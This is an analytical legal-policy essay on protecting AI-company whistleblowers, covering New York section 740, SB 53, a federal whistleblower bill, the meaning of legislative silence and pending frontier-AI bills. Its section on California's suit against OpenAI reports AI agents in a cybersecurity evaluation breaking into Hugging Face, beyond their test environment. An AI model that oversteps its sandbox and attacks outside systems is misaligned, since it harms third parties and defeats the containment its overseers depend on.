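Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. A version of the bill that California's committee described had separate whistleblower protections for employees and contractors. But Public Press reports that New York will instead rely on its existing law, section 740, to protect AI employees who report dangers.

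Section 740 has no minimum number of victims and does not require the employee to work on safety. LawAI notes that New York's protections also cover contractors. For most employees, the 2021 amendment gives broader protection than the clauses California wrote specifically for AI, although New York's legislators did not write it with AI in mind.

A general statute also avoids the business groups' objection to singling out one industry. Its main limitation is that an employee who works in California would usually have to rely on California law instead.

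### The federal bill and an "appropriate" response

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in 2025 with co-sponsors from both parties, and Representatives Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte introduced a companion bill in the House. Bullock and Arnold wrote in June 2025 that the bill seemed as likely to pass as any AI measure and had met no substantial resistance from industry. It lapses unless both chambers pass it before that Congress ends in early January 2027.

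The bill would protect reports to appropriate officials or inside the company, and would stop employers from using contracts to waive its protections. It would cover substantial and specific dangers to public safety, public health or national security, with no minimum number of deaths. Including national security would help employees who warn about espionage or military uses of a model.

Bullock and Arnold illustrate the need for broader protection with a company whose tests show that users can persuade a new model to plan and execute devastating cyberattacks. The evaluators expect tens of millions of dollars in damage and crippled infrastructure. The company adds safeguards that its staff think are easy to evade, misrepresents the test results in public and releases the model. Under SB 53, an employee could not report the attacks as a catastrophic risk if a human would direct them. The estimated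 financial damage is also far below the law's $1 billion threshold. She would do better to report the company's misleading statements, if they concerned its framework or a risk that met the law's definition of catastrophic. Under the federal bill, she could report the danger itself.

However, Bullock and Arnold describe the bill as covering a company's "failure to appropriately respond" to such a danger. On this wording, a report of danger may be protected only if the company also handled the danger badly.

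There is a reasonable case for this condition. It gives managers a chance to fix the problem and discourages employees from reporting dangers the company is already dealing with. New York's rule on notifying a supervisor first has a similar aim.

But New York's requirement depends on what the employee herself did, whereas the federal wording depends on how well the company responded, which she may know little about. The federal wording could also leave the earliest warnings unprotected. When an employee first tells her manager about a danger, the company has not yet had a chance to respond, so there may be no failure for her to report. If the manager dismissed her that afternoon, the company could argue that the law did not cover her report.

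The word "appropriately" also raises the same dispute as *Pierce*. A developer could say that qualified people had considered the danger and decided the remaining risk was acceptable. A court would then have to decide whether that response was appropriate, and experts might disagree.

Congress could avoid these problems by protecting a reasonable belief in the danger itself and addressing internal notice in a separate clause. If it keeps the phrase, courts could reduce the problems by asking only whether the employee reasonably believed the company's response was inadequate.

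### The evaluator under five laws

The evaluator warned her manager, and then a public authority, that her company had done too little to test whether a model could assist cyberattacks. The table assumes that no law specifically requires more tests, that each law covers her job, and that the federal bill has passed.

| Law | Is her report protected? | What her case depends on |
|---|---|---|
| California section 1102.5 alone | No | She does not suspect a violation of law |
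| SB 53, as a report of a violation | Yes, if a large developer promised the tests in its published framework | How specific the promise was, and whether she has good grounds to think the company broke it |
| SB 53, as a report of a lawful danger | Probably not | Whether the model could conduct an attack without meaningful human oversight, and whether the harm could reach the threshold. The authority must be the Attorney General or a federal body |
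| New York section 740 | Possibly | Whether an untested capability can be a "substantial and specific" danger to public health or safety. She has already notified her manager |
| British law | Possibly | Whether people's health or safety is "likely" to be endangered. If no regulator covers the matter, she must meet the stricter conditions for wider disclosure |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Possibly | Whether the danger is substantial and specific, and whether her manager's inaction was a failure to respond appropriately |

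The lawful-danger clause in SB 53 fails her mainly because of one change to the bill. The July draft counted a model's capacity to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack" as a dangerous capability, which is exactly her concern. The enacted version counts only attacks a model carries out with no meaningful human oversight. She would have no claim under that clause if she feared that criminals would use the model as a tool, even if they could kill thousands of people, but she might have one if she feared that the model could choose targets and attack them by itself.

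Her best argument in California is therefore that her company broke a promise in its framework. She should read that document before she speaks to anyone, because her protection may depend on whether the company promised particular tests or only "appropriate" ones. In New York or Britain she could focus on the danger, but she would have to explain why a capability nobody had properly tested was more than a speculative threat.

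## Whether legislative silence on AI risk is a decision

No statute specifies how much testing a frontier developer must do before releasing a model, so a judge who follows the democratic-deference rationale would probably rule against the evaluator. The judge would reason, correctly, that no legislature has decided that the evaluator's company did anything wrong. But this does not mean that a legislature has decided the company's conduct was acceptable.

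Legislative silence is deliberate permission when legislators considered the conduct and chose to leave it lawful. It is a non-decision when they never settled the question, whether because they didn't notice it, ran out of time or failed to agree.

A court that penalizes conduct legislators deliberately permitted replaces their judgment with its own. If legislators have made no judgment about the conduct, the court has none to replace, though it may have other reasons to rule for the company.

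### Where the idea of a non-decision comes from

In the early 1960s, many political scientists measured power by looking at who won when a public body made a decision. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued in *Two Faces of Power* (1962) that this missed half of the subject, because people also exercise power by sustaining values and procedures that keep certain issues "out of the public domain". When they do this most successfully, nobody can trace it to a decision on any particular issue.

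The next year, Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, gave an example from a study of a small town. Its school administrators kept serious grievances to themselves, knowing that rural values dominated the town, that few of its leaders were professionals and that it settled every issue by unanimous vote. The administrators made no demands, so the leaders had none to reject. Bachrach and Baratz distinguished this from "deciding not to act", which they counted as a decision.

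Their concept is narrower than the one used here, which also covers deadlock and inattention. Legislators now debate AI risk openly, so the subject as a whole is no longer a non-decision in their sense, though particular dangers may be. An employee who has seen a worrying test result and fears dismissal is in much the same position as the school administrators. If she says nothing, legislators cannot respond to what she knows. A court that then treats the legislature's silence as a reason to leave her unprotected helps to prolong that silence.

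Debnam's *Nondecisions and Power* argues that the concept of a nondecision is not a useful analytic tool and that the ordinary study of decisions could serve the same purpose. This is a fair warning for judges, who cannot easily prove why something did not happen. It is safer to start with what lawmakers considered and ask what each vote, veto or order settled.

The U.S. Supreme Court gave a related warning in *Helvering v. Hallock* (1940), which overruled 1935 decisions that had let some trusts escape estate tax because of fine differences in their wording. Congress had not overturned those decisions, but Justice Frankfurter refused to infer that it approved of them. He wrote that explaining Congress's inaction when Congress had given no reason for it meant venturing into "speculative unrealities". Congress might not have noticed the decisions, and the Treasury might have had tactical reasons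 for not requesting a change.

Although *Hallock* concerned legislative silence about how courts had read a statute, Frankfurter's reasons apply to silence about a danger too. But he also remarked that he had seen no sign of even a bill on the subject in a "committee pigeon-hole", which suggests that a rejected bill, such as the one in Texas, might be better evidence than silence.

### Austin v. HealthTrust: a rejected bill

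Lynda Gail Austin had been an emergency room nurse at a Texas hospital for about fifteen years when, in July 1992, she noticed that another nurse, Clay Adam, seemed to be under the influence of drugs. She soon learned that he was giving patients prescription medicine without a doctor's authorization, and she reported him to their supervisor, Patrick Lilley, who was a friend of Adam's family. By her account, Lilley told her to keep it to herself, began to scrutinize her work and dismissed her on December 1.

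In *Austin v. HealthTrust*, Austin asked the Supreme Court of Texas to create a claim for employees who report conduct with "a probable adverse effect upon the public", wording that one of the court's judges had suggested in 1990. The claim could have covered reports of lawful dangers as well as crimes like Adam's. The court refused to create it, in a majority opinion by Justice Owen (1998).

Owen pointed to a 1995 bill that would have protected any private employee who reported in good faith either a violation of law or an activity that would otherwise probably harm the public. A legislative committee rejected that version. A substitute protected only reports of violations, and the legislature did not pass that either.

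Texas legislators therefore had both a danger standard and a legality requirement before them, whereas the opinion in *Geary* does not show that Pennsylvania's did. But they adopted neither, so the bill's failure does not show that they thought reports of illegality deserved protection and reports of danger did not. Their reasons are also uncertain. According to a transcript published by Texas Courts (1998), a lawyer urging the court to act told the judges that the bill had failed over its guidelines, particularly a question about "sole cause", rather than over whether whistleblowers should have a claim. The lawyer had an interest in saying so, but Owen's opinion does not give the committee's reasons.

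Owen's better argument rested on the many specific statutes Texas had passed. They protected public employees, nursing home staff and people who worked with hazardous chemicals, among others. Some allowed punitive damages while others allowed only lost wages, the deadline to sue was 90 days or 180 depending on the statute, and some required employees to go to an agency first. A court could not set a different deadline for each industry or create an agency, and a general whistleblower claim would let employees avoid the limits legislators had chosen.

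One of these statutes covered Austin's situation. It required nurses to report a colleague who exposed patients to unnecessary risk or was likely to be impaired by drugs, and let them sue if an employer punished them for reporting. The report had to go to the state's Board of Nurse Examiners, and Austin did not allege that she had sent one there.

This was a good reason to rule against Austin, because legislators had dealt with her problem in detail, but it is a weaker reason to rule against someone in an industry they had never considered. When Texas legislators looked closely at a profession, they sometimes chose to protect reports of danger. The nursing statute covered reports of unnecessary risks to patients whether or not anyone had broken the law, and another statute protected physicians who reported a colleague as a continuing threat to public welfare.

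Two judges agreed with the result but worried about the opinion's tone. Justice Gonzalez wrote for them that judges had created the at-will rule and could still change it. Owen did not quite deny this, writing that the legislature's choices informed the court's decision but did not bind it.

### Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine: a decision not to regulate

In 1995, Jeanne Sprietsma fell from a ski boat, and the propeller killed her. Her husband, Rex, sued the motor's manufacturer in Illinois, arguing that the motor was unreasonably dangerous without a propeller guard. The manufacturer replied that the Coast Guard, which sets federal safety standards for boats, had considered requiring guards and decided not to.

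In 1988 the Coast Guard asked an advisory council to study propeller accidents, and a subcommittee spent 18 months on the work. The subcommittee found that propeller guards might prevent cuts but make blunt injuries more likely, and that they reduced power and speed. It also found that no simple design would suit every boat and that fitting guards to all existing boats would be prohibitively expensive. It recommended no regulation, and the Coast Guard agreed in 1990.

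The Illinois Supreme Court treated the Coast Guard's decision not to require propeller guards as a ruling that no such requirement was appropriate. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Justice Stevens accepted that the decision was "undoubtedly intentional and carefully considered", but the agency had found only that the evidence did not justify a federal regulation. It had not called guards unsafe or decided that states should not require them. A jury could therefore still find that this kind of motor, on this kind of boat, needed a guard.

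Stevens contrasted the case with *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), in which federal regulators had deliberately allowed carmakers a choice. The regulators wanted carmakers to introduce several kinds of automatic crash protection gradually, so a lawsuit that effectively required airbags would have frustrated their plan.

*Sprietsma* was about whether federal law displaced state law, and the federal boating statute expressly preserved common-law liability. The decision does not govern when a state court may create a new whistleblower claim. But it shows that a public body can study a danger closely, choose not to regulate it, and still leave open whether a particular company behaved acceptably.

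### Three tests for legislative silence

These cases suggest three tests for whether silence amounts to deliberate permission:

1. **Did anyone put this question to the body?** A vote on whether states may regulate AI is not a vote on how much testing a model needs.
2. **Did the body have the authority to settle the question and the information to judge it?** A committee cannot speak for a whole legislature, and legislators cannot knowingly accept a risk they have not heard about.
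3. **Did it give a reason that covers this risk?** The Coast Guard's reasons covered a rule for the whole country's boats, not the choice of motor for one of them.

The Texas bill passes the first test on whistleblower protection but does poorly on the others. The small-employer exemption in *Weaver v. Harpster* does much better because Pennsylvania's legislature wrote it into the statute.

When a court interprets legislative silence, it also matters what the legislature did not address. Legislators may have said nothing about how much risk a company may take, as in *Sprietsma*, or nothing about whether to protect an employee who reports it, as in *Austin*. They can decide either question separately, for example by requiring a test without protecting employees who report that the company skipped it, or by protecting warnings about a risk they have not decided how to regulate.

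### The veto of SB 1047

California came close to a decision on AI risk in 2024, when both chambers passed SB 1047, which would have banned the release of unreasonably dangerous models. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill after what San Francisco Public Press describes as intense pressure from 165 opponents on the industry's side.

The democratic-deference rationale is that courts should respect elected legislatures, and this legislature voted to forbid the conduct before the governor vetoed the bill. It is therefore odd to cite the bill's failure as evidence that legislators found the risk acceptable. A defender of the legality requirement could still say that the state considered such a rule and rejected it, since a veto is a legitimate part of making law and the bill has no legal force.

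Like the Coast Guard, Newsom rejected one general rule without calling the underlying risk acceptable. He opposed selecting models by size and cost because smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and in his veto message he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. The veto therefore passes the first test and part of the second, since Newsom had the authority to block the bill, but fails the third.

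### Votes and orders about who may regulate

On July 1, 2025, the U.S. Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a provision that would have used federal broadband money to discourage states from regulating AI. This near-unanimous vote was about whether to restrain the states. A senator who wanted strict AI rules and one who disliked federal interference could both vote the same way, and neither had to say how much risk a developer may take.

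President Trump took the opposite side of this dispute in an executive order of December 11, 2025. San Francisco Public Press reports that the order aimed to prevent "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes". It directed the attorney general to sue to overturn state AI regulations and threatened to withhold high-speed internet funding from states that did not comply.

The order is not good evidence of deliberate permission, because the president lacked the authority to grant it. A president can direct federal lawyers and, within limits, federal spending, but cannot repeal a state statute by order. The objection to a patchwork of state laws is also an argument for one set of rules, which could be strict or lenient. The order did not settle the federal government's own approach either. A year later, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) said that a bill requiring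 approval before the release of advanced models would in effect formalize what the Trump administration was already doing. A White House body called the SI Force had also given frontier developers until December 31, 2026 to hire outside safety auditors.

Members of Congress changed their minds just as quickly about preemption, which is when federal law overrides state law. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill, described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, it would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, while stopping states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". In July, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would have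 set uniform national standards, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports. By December, none of the three main bills would have overridden stronger state laws.

These disputes could still affect whistleblowers, because a ban on state laws that target AI development might override the clauses in SB 53 that protect AI employees. It would be less likely to override New York's section 740, which applies to every industry. The evaluator could therefore lose some protection because Congress had decided who should regulate AI, even if it had never discussed whether reports like hers should be protected.

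### What the threshold in SB 53 settles

SB 53 is the best candidate for a real decision. California's legislature enacted it after long debate and set the minimum harm for a catastrophic risk at 50 victims or $1 billion. One could read that threshold as Justice Baer read Pennsylvania's exemption for small employers, and conclude that California has chosen to tolerate smaller harms.

But the statute's 50-person threshold only decides which risks trigger special duties, such as publishing a safety framework. Criminal law and personal injury law still apply to a company that endangers 40 people. San Francisco Public Press reports that Wiener called the bill a "light touch", which suggests that legislators began with the worst dangers and left the rest for later. It is also hard to see 50 as a considered view of acceptable harm when the drafts had said 100 until that summer.

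Legislators did make choices about other parts of the bill. They cut the maximum fine for catastrophic incidents from $10 million to $1 million and dropped a requirement for outside audits. A court that awarded damages because a company had not hired an auditor would restore a requirement that legislators had removed.

The same is true of the whistleblower clauses, which the legislature narrowed in September 2025. If an excluded contractor asked a California court for equivalent protection, the company could rely on *Austin*. The choice passes the first test, and legislators plainly had the authority to make it. Its weak point is that nobody has published a reason for it. Lawmakers who adopt a narrow text in the last days of a session may have weighed the consequences, or may just have accepted what the negotiators could agree on.

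Such late changes fit the pattern Bachrach and Baratz described better than most of this history does. David Evan Harris, a former Meta researcher who helped lawmakers draft AI bills, told a U.S. Senate hearing in 2024 that industry lobbyists in California asked for "shall" to be changed to "may", sometimes at the last minute. He predicted that bold legislators would face many rounds of such requests. The enacted words still bind a court, but they are poor evidence that the legislature had a considered view about anything they do not cover.

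### Three bills before Congress

As of early December 2026, members of Congress have three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI, according to Hashim and colleagues. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and give the government power to block dangerous ones. They differ on how much they would decide about risk:

| Proposal | What it would require | What it would leave open |
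|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Approval before a developer releases an advanced model | How much risk the regulator should accept |
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Compliance with government safety standards, tests by government evaluators inside companies, and limits on the growth of capabilities if the regulator asks for them | What the standards should say, and what happens in the 18 months before most of them apply |
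| Revised FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Evaluations by independent organizations, but no binding federal safety standards | How much safety a developer must achieve, unless the government blocks its model |

None of these is law, so they show only that someone has put the question to Congress. Beyer said in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) that he and his colleagues were still seeking advice on their text. Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", so even its sponsors do not mean it to settle how much risk states should allow.

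Congress has had trouble voting on AI at all. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. That week, Trahan and Beyer led a bipartisan appeal to House leaders to act, and Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their own bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) partly attributed the lack of consensus to the president's opposition to regulation.

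A court can infer very little about what the majority thinks from a bill that never gets a vote. Leaders may hold it back because they oppose it, expect to lose, or have run out of time. Frankfurter made a similar point about the Treasury. This limit applies equally to both sides, so the evaluator cannot cite an unpassed MONITOR Act as proof that Congress considers untested models unacceptable.

If Congress passed one of these bills, such as the MONITOR Act, and the regulator approved the evaluator's model after seeing full results on cyberattacks, her company would have something close to deliberate permission. Ortho might have had the same in *Pierce* if the FDA had approved its tests. But approval would not cover a danger that the company had hidden or never measured, and it would count for even less if her complaint was that the regulator had received a misleading summary.

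The revised FRONTIER Act would be harder to interpret. If Congress passed it over proposals with binding standards, the absence of standards would be a choice. That choice might reflect a belief that companies should decide how safe to be, or that the government should learn more before setting rules. The second belief would support protecting people who have the information.

### California's suit against OpenAI

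A company can also face legal action over conduct that no AI statute mentions. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times's *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

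SB 53 does not set a standard for how securely a developer must isolate models during tests. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported in August that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add such a standard to the FRONTIER Act after the incident. The lack of such language in the July bill is therefore better explained by events than by a decision that weak isolation was acceptable.

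Foreseeable harm and inadequate precautions are familiar ideas from negligence law, which makes people liable for injuries they cause by failing to take reasonable care. California's Civil Code imposes a general duty of this kind on AI developers, as it does on drivers and landlords. Roberts made a similar argument from product liability in his dissent in *Geary*. The suit is weeks old and has not established that OpenAI broke any law. But if it succeeds, it will show that silence in the AI statutes did not amount to permission.

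That might not help an employee who warned about the safeguards in June. She could argue that she suspected a breach of the Civil Code, and section 1102.5 covers violations of any state statute. Her company would reply that the duty is too general to count, and that a company is not usually liable for negligence until it has injured someone. Her argument would be much stronger after the break-in. A company can therefore be liable under general law even if the employee who first warned of the danger was not protected.

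### The case for hearing from employees first

Under the democratic-deference rationale, courts should leave a decision to the people with the authority to make it. This rationale is much weaker if nobody has decided how much risk is acceptable, because the people with that authority may need information that only employees have.

Boating safety offers a modest example. In 1958, Congress told the states to compile accident statistics and send them to the federal government. Stevens, describing the history of the 1971 boating safety statute, thought these figures had presumably helped persuade Congress to act. Collecting the reports made a decision possible without committing Congress to any particular standard.

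Whistleblowers could do the same for risks that do not yet appear in accident figures. Suppose a developer runs 20 tests for dangerous capabilities and publishes only the 15 with reassuring results. Legislators who see only those might reasonably decide that no rule is needed. If an employee tells them about the other five, they may still decide that, but they will have considered all 20 results. A rule that lets the company fire her for telling them makes it more likely that legislators will decide against a rule after seeing only the 15, even though no one chose that outcome.

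This argument supports confidential reports to officials better than other kinds of disclosure. It gives less support to an employee who refuses to work, since legislators may learn nothing from her refusal. It also depends on the report reaching someone who can use it. A warning that stays with a manager may make a product safer without informing the legislature.

### Liberty, disagreement and the risk of taking sides

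A defender of the legality requirement doesn't have to claim that silence is a decision. They can argue instead that people in a free society may do what the law does not forbid. A company does not need legislators' approval before it releases a product, and it is entitled to manage its staff while the law is silent. On this view, it doesn't matter whether legislators accepted the risk or never considered it.

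This is a serious reply, but it is no longer an argument about democracy. It depends on the assumption that the company should be free both to continue its conduct and to dismiss employees until legislators say otherwise. Those are separate freedoms, since protecting a report does not prohibit the conduct it describes. The evaluator could also appeal to liberty, because no law forbids her to tell an official what she has seen. A general preference for freedom does not settle whose freedom should give way, so the company needs some version of the employer-autonomy rationale to show that hers should.

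The company has a better argument when experts disagree about whether a model is dangerous. A judge then has no obvious way to tell a reasonable fear from an unreasonable one, and Stern's test in *Mamlin* would leave the question to legislators. But even if legislators should settle the disagreement, that does not explain why they should hear about it only from the employees whom companies choose to send. Disagreement does make it important to limit protection to reports with specific facts, because an official can use an account of a skipped test more easily than another opinion about the future.

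The hardest objection to answer is that protecting reports of danger could favor one side. A danger standard protects an employee who says that a model is too risky, but not a colleague who says that the company is exaggerating the risk, perhaps to win rules that would burden its smaller competitors, or that people are dying because a medical model has been delayed. If the law shields only the first employee, officials will hear more alarming reports than reassuring ones, and legislators may regulate too strictly.

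The present rule is also biased, because companies decide which results to publish and which staff to send to hearings. A legislature could reduce this problem without simply replacing one bias with another if it protected specific information important for judging a serious risk, whether that information makes the risk look larger or smaller. A colleague who knows that a frightening test result came from a faulty experiment would then have the same protection as the evaluator who reports the result. This rule would cover more reports than a danger standard, so it would need strict limits on who could receive them.

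### What courts may do and what legislatures may choose

Showing that legislative silence is not a decision removes one reason to rule against the evaluator, but it does not give a court a clear mandate of public policy. In a state like Wisconsin or California, she would still need a constitutional or statutory provision to support her claim.

SB 53 might be such a statute, because it reflects a California policy that developers should assess and reduce catastrophic risks. A judge who followed the Michigan court's approach in *Stegall* could rely on that policy even if nobody had violated the law. But the judge would also have to consider what legislators removed from the bill, including wording on assisted cyberattacks that would have covered the evaluator's concern. Protecting her report anyway would come close to restoring the deleted words. The judge would have a stronger basis for protecting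 a report about a danger that never appeared in the drafts.

In a state without a frontier AI statute, judges have no such deletions to respect, but they also have less law to build on. Those who rule for the company could say that they lack a standard, or that they are unwilling to limit managers' discretion without one, rather than cite the legislature's silence as approval. Legislators would then know that the court had left open whether the danger was acceptable.

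Legislatures have much more freedom. They can protect a report without an existing policy, and they can do so because they have not yet made up their minds about the risk. They can also reasonably decline to protect reports. A legislature that puts its own evaluators inside companies, as the SAFE AI Act would, may expect to learn most of what it needs without relying on employees.

They could also adopt a danger standard for a limited time. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act, most of its measures would take 18 months to start. During that period, Congress could protect confidential reports to the new regulator about serious danger, and require a new vote to extend the protection. By then the regulator would know how many reports had arrived, how many contained useful facts and how often companies had complained of abuse.
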